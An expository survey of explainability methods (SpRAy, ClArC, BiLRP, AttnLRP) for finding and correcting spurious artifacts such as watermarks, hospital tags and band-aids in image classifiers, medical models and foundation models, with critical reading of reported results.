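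Later work has mostly accepted the recommendation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as a mainly exploratory tool and aims to make their use more systematic by tracking them through training, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with *Breakout*. It also cites a 2021 study in which the maps of Atari agents came to resemble the gaze of human players as the agents improved. Resemblance to human gaze is a different standard from the one Atrey and colleagues set, because a map can match where people look even if the agent uses those pixels for something else.

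## Searching ImageNet and medical images for artifacts and removing them

A person can read the eigenvalues of every class and look through the promising clusters when there are twenty classes, but the standard version of ImageNet has a thousand. Many image classifiers start from networks already trained on ImageNet, so an artifact in it can end up in models built for different tasks. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) adapted SpRAy to a dataset of this size in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, and then tried to stop a trained network from using the artifacts they found.

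### Ranking a thousand classes

SpRAy's eigenvectors place each heatmap in a low-dimensional space where similar heatmaps lie close together. Anders and colleagues cluster the heatmaps of each class in several ways. They use Fisher discriminant analysis to measure how cleanly the clusters separate, comparing the distances between cluster centres with the spread of points around each centre.

Suppose one cluster has points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and another has points at 10, 11 and 12. The squared distances of the two centres from the overall mean add up to 50, and the squared distances of the points from their own centres add up to 4, so their ratio is 12.5. For clusters at 4, 5, 6 and 6, 7, 8, the ratio is 0.5. The class's score $\tau$ is the average of this ratio over the different clusterings, and a person starts with the classes with the highest scores.

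To check the ranking, the researchers looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 picked at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of an artifact. In the other two groups it was no better than chance, and even the lowest-ranked classes contained an occasional artifact. (The researchers decided for themselves what counted as an artifact, so the check measures agreement with their own judgement.)

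They ran the search on VGG-16, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, and found artifacts in these classes among others:

- **laptop**: many near-copies of one computer-drawn laptop lid, seen from the same angle with different designs printed on it
- **mountain bike**: a grey border and a watermark
- **garbage truck**: a watermark in the bottom left corner
- **carton**: Chinese characters across the middle of the picture, and an Alibaba watermark that also turns up in many other classes
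- **stole** (a kind of shawl): mannequin heads, and pictures with rounded corners
- **swimming trunks**: men's upper bodies

The last step still needs a person, because a cluster can stand out without being an artifact. For swimming trunks, Anders and colleagues left out one cluster at a time and recalculated $\tau$ to see which clusters contributed most to it. The top two contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies came third out of 32.

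Anders and colleagues hold that upper bodies should not count towards "swimming trunks" at all, but this is debatable, because men in swimming trunks usually show their upper bodies outside ImageNet too. The heatmaps can't determine whether upper bodies are an artifact or useful context, because that depends on what the classifier is for.

Finding the upper bodies also required a different kind of heatmap. The original SpRAy suits artifacts with a fixed position, such as watermarks that are always in the same corner, so Anders and colleagues also clustered the relevance that LRP assigns to units in the hidden layers. The clusters for the laptop lids and the mountain-bike border separated best at the input, but those for swimming trunks separated best at a hidden layer, where the units respond more to what is in the picture than to exactly where it is.

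Anders and colleagues also used ISIC 2019, the collection of skin photographs, and Adience, a collection of faces. The artifacts in both were already known, so these experiments tested how to remove artifacts rather than how to find them. In ISIC 2019, colourful band-aids appear only beside harmless moles. In Adience, shirt collars are common in photographs labelled "male" and rare in those labelled "female".

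### Class Artifact Compensation

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) keeps the affected pictures and acts only on the artifact. Deleting the pictures and training again would take a lot of compute for a large network, and would discard whatever else the network could learn from them.

Computing a concept activation vector for an artifact requires examples of one class with and without the artifact, which SpRAy's clusters can supply. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in some hidden layer, and its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector $v$. Both sets come from the same class because otherwise $v$ might capture the difference between, say, trucks and cartons instead of the watermark.

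For a picture with activations $a$, ClArC then computes

$$h(a) = a + \big(v^{\top} z - v^{\top} a\big)\,v$$

where $z$ is a reference point. This moves the picture along $v$ until it has the same amount of the artifact direction as $z$, and leaves every direction at right angles to $v$ unchanged. The two versions differ in their choice of $z$:

- **Projective ClArC (P-ClArC)** uses the average of the clean pictures. It becomes an extra layer in the network and gives every picture a typical clean value. In its original form it needs no further training.
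- **Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC)** uses the average of the pictures with the artifact. It adds the artifact to a random share of the training pictures from all classes, and the later layers continue training. The artifact no longer says anything about the class, so the network has to use other features. If the artifact is a fixed watermark, one can simply paste it into the pictures.

Suppose the first of two hidden units responds to wheels and the second to a watermark. A garbage truck has activations $(4, 6)$, the clean average is $(3, 1)$, and $v = (0, 1)$. P-ClArC moves the truck to $(4, 1)$, which removes the watermark and keeps the wheels. But if the linear classifier had learned the tilted direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, perhaps because the watermarked trucks happened to show more wheels, the result would be about $(1.2, 2.3)$. This would remove most of the evidence for a truck and leave part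 of the watermark.

### Accuracy before and after

The clearest success was with handwritten digits. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, colouring 20% of the examples of a different digit for each. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with the same share of coloured digits. When every test image was coloured, some fell to 10% because they classified every image as the coloured digit. After further training with A-ClArC, all of them scored nearly as well when every image was coloured as on the ordinary test.

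The researchers tested A-ClArC on 100 ImageNet classes by pasting one artifact at a time into every validation picture. They compared it with a control network that had the same extra training without the artifact. The A-ClArC network did clearly better than the control when every picture contained the Chinese characters from "carton", and slightly better with the mannequin head. It showed no real improvement with the Alibaba watermark or the rounded corners. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not visibly drop.

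The largest gain was for a cutting pattern from the class "jigsaw puzzle". When every picture had the pattern, the control network's accuracy collapsed, while the A-ClArC network's stayed at about 50%. But Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is the only feature that defines the class in many of its pictures. A network that learns to ignore it may therefore be ignoring a real feature of the class rather than an artifact.

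The garbage-truck watermark was bright in the heatmaps, but pasting it into other pictures barely lowered the accuracy of either network. The heatmaps alone would have suggested a more serious problem. The watermark may raise the garbage-truck score of a picture that already shows a truck without being enough to make a network classify another object as one.

A mannequin head or a band-aid looks different in every picture, so for artifacts like these the researchers mostly tested the correction inside the network. They added $v$ to the activations of every picture and checked whether ClArC restored the original output. For the skin classifier, which had a test accuracy of 82.15%, one such test of P-ClArC gave these average probabilities:

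| | Correct class | "Melanocytic nevus" (harmless mole) |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Band-aid direction added | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Band-aid direction added, P-ClArC applied | 0.96 | 0.52 |

P-ClArC removes the same direction that the test added, and the probabilities come from the training pictures, so the nearly perfect result shows only that the direction favours the harmless class and that the projection works as designed. It doesn't show that the classifier diagnoses better when a real band-aid is in view. Anders and colleagues recognise this problem and use heatmaps as a second check. In three example pictures, relevance moved from the band-aid to the mole when they corrected a deeper layer. When they corrected the layer used for the figures in the table, the mole often lost relevance too.

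On real test pictures from Adience, the correction at the deepest layer tested repaired 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it spoiled 0.4% of the correct predictions on men and 0.9% of those on women. Because the original network was right 94.02% of the time, the spoiled predictions outnumbered the repaired ones and overall accuracy fell. The collar direction came only from pictures of men and transferred badly to women. In one picture it treated a pearl necklace as a collar.

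Anders and colleagues value P-ClArC as a quick way to estimate how well a network would do without the artifact. They do not expect it to make the network generalise better, because the weights do not adapt.

### Reveal2Revise

Correcting a network for one artifact is rarely enough, because it may then rely on another. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) therefore organises the work as a cycle called Reveal2Revise, in which one finds a suspicious pattern, models it as a direction in a hidden layer, corrects the network, re-evaluates it and repeats the process. The paper adds tools that reduce manual labelling, including one that locates the artifact in each image.

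The cycle starts with a few examples from an unusual cluster. From these one computes a first direction $v$ and gives every picture in the dataset a bias score,

$$s = v^{\top} a$$

A person reviews the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels, and recomputes $v$ from the larger set. Applying LRP to $s$ instead of to the network's output locates the artifact. The heatmap shows which pixels produced the artifact signal, and a threshold turns it into a mask.

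Pahde and colleagues tried this on four medical collections. They looked for artifacts that were already in the data and for others that they had inserted into one class:

| Collection | Task | Already present | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Melanoma in skin photographs | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers | Black circle, as from a microscope |
| HyperKvasir | Abnormalities in the gut | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
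| CheXpert | Enlarged heart in chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness |
| PTB-XL | Heart disease in electrical heart recordings | None considered | Static noise in the first second of one lead |

No single search method was best for all the artifacts. In the melanoma photographs, clustering the pixel heatmaps exposed the black circle but did not group the pictures with rulers, because a ruler can lie anywhere in a picture. Clustering the relevance in a hidden layer did group them. The researchers also clustered the network's units instead of the pictures, which revealed groups of units that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. For the X-rays, SpRAy clearly showed the extra brightness, but clustering the units did not.

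In the heart recordings, both approaches exposed the static noise. But Pahde and colleagues report that a dominant artifact, such as this noise or the timestamps, may not stand out as an outlier, because the network normally relies on it. They recommend also examining the typical strategies within a class. They detected every artifact they set out to find, but they knew what to look for and could change methods until it appeared.

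The bias score worked well as an aid for sorting pictures. A direction from a suitable layer usually separated pictures with and without an artifact better than any single unit did. The score also found pictures with unlabeled rulers and pacemakers. Locating the artifact within a picture was less reliable. For the black circle, the masks overlapped poorly with the true area because the networks mainly used the circle's edge.

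Pahde and colleagues then corrected the networks, using ClArC and a method that penalises sensitivity to the masked area, and report that the corrected networks were more robust. They warn of "collateral damage" when the artifact and a valid feature share a direction, as with the tilted $v$ above. For example, in melanoma detection, the colours of a lesion may be entangled with natural differences in skin tone. A newer variant of P-ClArC limits the damage by correcting only images that seem to contain the artifact.

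Doctors are needed to judge the clusters as well as to label them, because an unusual strategy can be valid but rarely needed, and it takes medical knowledge to tell such a strategy from an artifact. For example, pacemakers are more common in X-rays of people with an enlarged heart, but a pacemaker is not a sign that the heart is enlarged. A network that relies on pacemakers will miss patients with enlarged hearts who don't have one yet.

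### Five corrections on very little data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods under conditions closer to those of a small hospital study. They used nine datasets, two from each of four image collections and one from a fifth. Each had two classes and one known spurious correlation, and most had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the stricter versions, the spurious feature was present in 98% of one class and 2% of the other.

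Each combination of class and spurious feature forms a group, so a dataset has four groups. The rare groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images each. Delzer and Bender scored the methods by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups, so a classifier that relies on the spurious feature alone gets about 50%. As with the horse classifier, ordinary accuracy hid this reliance. In one dataset, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. The network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but on the test set its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its accuracy on the worst group was 1.8%.

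The methods were:

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)**, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO)**, which trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC**, followed here by some further training.
- **Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC)**, which trains the network with an added penalty, the squared slope of its output along $v$.
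- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)**, which alters each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the altered image really belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, it joins the training data with its old label.

All except CFKD need to know which group each image belongs to. Researchers usually assume that these labels exist. Delzer and Bender ran the methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which they could obtain for only five of the nine datasets. Averaged over the datasets, their results for average group accuracy, in per cent, are:

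| Method | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Five datasets, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

These results are stronger evidence for ClArC than the tests that added $v$ to the activations, because the test images were real combinations of class and feature. P-ClArC improved on the uncorrected network on every dataset, even with poor labels. CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets.

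CFKD's lead should be treated with some caution. Its teacher should be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a second network trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods had access to. A human teacher would have to judge four altered versions of each image, or about 4,000 pictures for a dataset of 1,000. Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. DFR had to reuse training images that the network had already memorised, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. Group DRO had to repair a finished network instead of training one from scratch. On one version of Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the hospital's colour cast was the spurious feature, CFKD brought no gain on average and lowered performance on the worst group.

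The hardest practical problem was choosing among the corrected models. With two validation images in a rare group, one lucky guess raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On a dataset of blond and non-blond celebrities, P-ClArC scored best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, but the sixth layer would have done best on the test set. On images of ovarian follicles with SpRAy labels, picking the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score was no better than picking one at random, and the chosen model did worse than the uncorrected network (68.8% against 72.5%).

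### How much a search can miss

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for the squares and background brightness, but they got worse as the spurious feature became more complicated. One dataset of faces had watermarks that varied from faint to bold, and only 10 images showed people who weren't smiling with a bold watermark. SpRAy's clusters assigned 30 images to that group, of which only 6 belonged there. Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels for the blond celebrities, where the spurious feature was gender.

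The researchers also had to draw the clusters by hand on maps of the heatmaps, after trying many layers and settings, because clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have drawn the same clusters.

The search sometimes found artifacts other than the planned ones. In one version of Camelyon17, the heatmaps grouped by a black bar that covered part of some images and occurred in only one class. For the celebrity images, they often grouped by background colour. These may have been real spurious correlations, in which case SpRAy was working as intended. But a prominent artifact can hide a more important one, and an auditor who found the black bar might well have stopped looking.

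There is no way to know what share of ImageNet's artifacts a search like this finds, because no complete list of them exists. The closest figure to a miss rate is the failure on four of nine datasets. It could be too high, because labelling every image is harder than noticing that an artifact exists, or too low, because a real auditor wouldn't know what to look for. Anders and colleagues also found that SpRAy did not reveal one network's use of a planted colour. SpRAy compares the images within a class, so it finds no second cluster if every image has the same artifact and the network relies on it in all of them.

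## Finding artifacts in foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on a broad collection of data so that others can build systems on it. Many image models of this kind learn without labels. They turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, so that related pictures get similar lists. To detect a disease, someone can then train a small classifier on the representations of a few hundred X-rays. But if the representations mostly record the writing on the X-rays, the classifier inherits the problem, and so does every other system that uses the model. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, calls such models a "single point of failure".

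Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for artifacts in four of these models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

### Dividing the similarity of two pictures

A model trained without labels has no "horse" score to pass back through the network. Kauffmann and colleagues explain the similarity of two pictures instead, which they measure by multiplying the two representations unit by unit and adding up the products:

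$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the value of unit $k$ for picture $x$. One score per pixel would hide something important, because a watermark in the first picture only adds to the similarity if it meets something suitable in the second. BiLRP, a method from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), therefore scores pairs of features, one from each picture. It runs ordinary LRP on every unit of the representation, once for each picture, and multiplies the results:

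$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x')$$

Suppose an X-ray has two features, a shadow on the lung and some printed text, and the representation has two units, $\Phi_1 = \text{shadow} + \text{text}$ and $\Phi_2 = 2 \times \text{text}$. One X-ray has a shadow of 1 and text of 2, the other a shadow of 2 and text of 1. Their representations are $(3, 4)$ and $(3, 2)$, so their similarity is $9 + 8 = 17$. BiLRP divides it like this:

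| | Shadow in the second X-ray | Text in the second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow in the first X-ray | 2 | 1 |
| Text in the first X-ray | 4 | 10 |

The four scores add up to 17, of which 10 comes from text matching text. Real 224 by 224 pixel pictures have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues pool the pixels into patches and leave out pairs with scores near zero.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs. The method averages the slopes of each encoder along a line from that encoder's baseline, then combines the two averages. With baselines of zero, it gives the same four numbers for the X-rays above. The paper uses it to match phrases in a caption with regions of a picture.

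### Text on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues' first case simulates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. They combined 342 positive and 193 negative images from a public GitHub collection with 2,597 older negative images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). To detect COVID-19, they trained a linear classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model whose developers had further trained the image model CLIP on radiology images and their captions.

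The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on positives and negatives, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images alone, balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negatives. (That is 10 out of only 25 test images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%.)

BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of positive X-rays to text-like annotations in both images. LRP heatmaps showed that the classifier also relied on such annotations, with markings in the upper right corner counting as evidence against COVID-19. Kauffmann and colleagues think this is why the GitHub negatives, whose markings differ from those on the NIH images, tend to be misclassified as positive. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by erasing the markings, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse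 tag.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from PubMedCLIP. All the positives but only about 6% of the training negatives came from GitHub, so any classifier that could tell the two sources apart could use the source as a shortcut. The researchers didn't train a comparison network on the X-rays from labels alone. PubMedCLIP's representations are better evidence that it contributes, because they cluster by source more than by disease and were formed without the classifier.

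### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The other three models were general-purpose. CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins make two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and learn to give both versions similar representations. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck and sixteen of fish. For comparison, they used a network of the same design trained with labels.

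For pairs of garbage truck images, CLIP's similarity score depended partly on a logo in the lower left corner, an artifact that Anders and colleagues had already found in this class. The scores from SimCLR and BarlowTwins depended on the trucks themselves. For pairs of fish images, the scores from all three models depended hardly at all on the fish and instead on the people holding them, specifically their faces for CLIP and their bodies for the other two.

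To measure the damage, the researchers pasted a similar logo into every truck picture, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. They also split the fish pictures into those with and without people. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Test pictures | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 85.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Trucks, logo on all | 80.5 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
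| Fish | 86.5 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| Fish with people | 83.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.2 |
| Fish without people | 82.5 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing. Only CLIP had relied on the logo in the heatmaps, and it lost 4.5 points when the logo was everywhere, while the other models lost at most 0.6. More than half of its errors on those pictures, 55.1%, were trucks wrongly classified as garbage trucks, against less than 15% for the other models. It also fits Anders and colleagues' finding that pasting in the watermark barely affected a network trained with labels. (The supplement is inconsistent about the starting point: its text gives CLIP 86.6% on unaltered trucks, its table 85.0%.)

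The fish result is weaker. Every model, including the one trained with labels, scored lower on both the pictures with people and the pictures without them than on the whole test set, which couldn't happen if these groups simply split the test set. The researchers had reweighted the classes in the group with people to break the link between people and certain fish, so part of each drop may come from the new mix of classes. On pictures without people, the network trained with labels had the largest drop. BarlowTwins' drop of 7.5 points on pictures with people does stand out. Over 70% of its errors on those pictures, and over 70% of SimCLR's, were guesses at the six classes in which people are most common, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

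Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training methods than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption, and a model can recognise two crops of a picture as the same scene just from a person in the middle. This explanation fits the pattern, but CLIP also learned from different data than the other two models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

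### Correcting the model underneath

ClArC and similar methods correct one classifier at a time. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the foundation model, because otherwise everyone who builds on it has to repeat the work. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the feature maps (groups of units that look for the same pattern across the picture) that responded most to text. The truck accuracies, in per cent, were:

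| Feature maps removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| Logo on every picture | 80.5 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps repaired nearly all the damage without hurting performance on ordinary trucks, though removing twenty was too many. The repair was tested only on this task, not on the X-rays, where errors matter most. Truck classification also can't measure how much worse CLIP became at tasks that require reading, such as recognising road signs.

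The paper also covers anomaly detection, where a model is trained only on images of faultless products and must flag defective ones. One simple detector scores a photograph by its distance to the most similar training photographs. To explain this score, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a virtual layer that converts the photograph into frequencies and back. The layer leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. LRP assigned some of the relevance to high frequencies, which represent fine detail, and much of this detail was noise in the background.

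They then resized the photographs with a better algorithm that smooths out such noise. Although the pictures had improved, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all the pictures before training raised it to 0.93. Some recovery was expected, since the blur removes the same detail as the new resizing. The blur also raised the F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, from 0.92 to 0.97 on the original pictures, which was not guaranteed.

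*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported Clever Hans effects in every detector it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues later wrote that they were the first to show these effects in unsupervised learning, which is not quite right for anomaly detection.

### LRP for transformers

All the representation models in Kauffmann and colleagues' study were convolutional networks, which suit the standard LRP rules. Language models and many newer image models are transformers. They process tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and use attention layers to pass information between them. Each token computes a raw score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $A$ that sum to 1. The output is a weighted mix of the tokens' values $V$:

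$$O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}\,V_{ip}$$

Here $j$ is the token receiving information, $i$ is a token supplying it, and $p$ is one of the numbers in $i$'s value. Basic LRP assumes that a unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) replaces basic LRP at the three operations where this assumption fails.

The softmax gives weights of $1/N$ when all $N$ raw scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. AttnLRP treats this part as a hidden bias. If $z_i$ are the raw scores, $s_i$ the resulting weights and $R'_i$ the relevance that reaches those weights from above, raw score $i$ receives

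$$R_i = z_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

This again multiplies slope by input, scaled by the incoming relevance. For raw scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 reaches the first weight, its raw score gets $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and the other 0.76 goes to the hidden bias. Most earlier LRP variants assigned all the relevance to the raw scores, which can make the results numerically unstable.

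Mixing the values causes a different problem, because both $A$ and $V$ depend on the input. For the product $3 \times 4 = 12$, slope times input gives 12 to each factor, or 24 in total. AttnLRP gives each factor half, which is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

Normalisation layers divide a token's numbers by a measure of their spread. Doubling every number also doubles the spread, so the output stays the same. The slopes times the inputs therefore add up to almost zero, and a hidden bias term would absorb almost all the relevance. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through the division unchanged. Earlier work introduced this shortcut, and Achtibat and colleagues justify it mathematically.

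They tested the method by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better:

| Method | Image transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| IG | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
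| Earlier LRP variant, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Earlier LRP variant, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

LRP and gradient times input, which coincide in simple networks of rectified linear units, differ greatly here. But in the image transformer, most of the gain comes from the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in the ordinary layers, and little comes from the new attention rules. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the gamma rule's strength needs careful tuning. The attention rules seem to matter more in the language model, though the size of the gain there may depend on how one implements the older variant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations left out the layers between the attention layers.

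### Artifacts in transformers

None of this shows that AttnLRP finds artifacts, and published cases in which it exposed a previously unknown one, in images or in text, are hard to find. Achtibat and colleagues used it to find units in a small language model that respond to cold places and to sweets. Switching off the first and amplifying the second made the model place ice bears in a candy store instead of the Arctic. This demonstrated control over the model's output, but it was not a search for dataset bias. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) mentions that BiLRP has also been used on language models that compare two texts.

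Most of the recent evidence about artifacts in transformers comes from other methods. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied transformer versions of CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few components, here 64 out of 30,000. They then scored each component by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. Because the components come after the last attention layer, the score doesn't have to be traced back through attention. The method found hundreds of unexpected components, which responded to things like lettering in the picture, words with two meanings and dataset artifacts. It also showed that a classifier for skin lesions relied on the background, and correcting this made the classifier more robust.

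*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discards tokens to see which ones affect the prediction. It identifies ImageNet classes where several models often rely on something other than the object. Better LRP rules would not catch every such fault. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations. If a classifier relies on the angle of an object, for example, its heatmap may just highlight the object.

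Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) did the most direct follow-up on X-rays in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. They examined the 144 attention heads of an image transformer on 200 images from the GitHub collection that Kauffmann and colleagues had used. A head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel. One head concentrated on the top left corner, where annotations often appear, in 62% of the images. When the researchers painted over that corner with the surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those images and stayed the same in the others.

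This shows that the head attends to the markings, but not that it affects the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more suspicious heads as well raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that the model must also store the annotation signal in many other places, and that testing its outputs cannot reveal the problem. The results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that these heads attend to the text but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. The transformer in which they first found the head was trained on ordinary photographs, so it could not have learned to associate hospital markings with disease.

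## Tests with planted artifacts and human users

Because no real dataset comes with a complete list of its artifacts, some researchers plant an artifact. They add it to the training images of one class, confirm that the model relies on it, and then check whether an explanation reveals it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital tag she doesn't know about. They conclude that the explanations they tested would help her only if she already knew what to look for and the artifact was plainly visible.

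### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In the experiment, the networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The artifacts were a small "MGH" hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each artifact marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

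Planting an artifact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired each of five kinds of sound with a background sound during training. Removing the background worsened recognition for four of the pairs, but made no significant difference for dog sounds paired with clock sounds.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore measure reliance with a spurious score:

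$$\text{score} = P\big(f(\tilde{x}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artifact, $\tilde{x}$ is the same image with the artifact added, $f$ gives the predicted class, and $j$ is the class that the artifact marks. Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them. Its score is 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers call a model spurious, or defective, if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

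This repeats, across a whole dataset, the test of pasting the source tag onto an image of a sports car. The thresholds exclude intermediate cases, so the experiment covers only models that depend very heavily on an artifact, which should be the easiest to detect. A weaker influence, like that of the garbage-truck watermark in ImageNet, would probably not have met the thresholds.

### Heatmaps of defective and normal models

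The attribution methods were the gradient, IG with a black baseline, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (the gradient with negative values discarded at each rectified linear unit). Neither LRP nor SpRAy was among them.

To compare heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high, while two random images usually score far below 0.1. They computed three measures:

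- **Known-artifact detection** compares the defective model's heatmap of an image containing the artifact with an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the two models' heatmaps of an image without the artifact. A high value means that the defective model's heatmap looks normal, so it gives the user no warning.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' heatmaps of an image with the artifact. A high value means that the normal model looks as guilty as the defective one. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal map.

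The table gives the results for the tag. Each cell shows the range for the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG, followed by the result for guided backpropagation in brackets.

| Measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-artifact detection | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
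| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) |

The heatmaps of both the defective and the normal models mark the tag, so someone who sees a bright tag cannot tell which model she has. For dogs, the normal model's gradient map is closer to the ideal map than the defective model's, at 0.76 against 0.71. This result is more damaging than the one about unknown artifacts because it also affects users who know what they are looking for. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes a study of watermarks, criticizes explanations in general on similar grounds.

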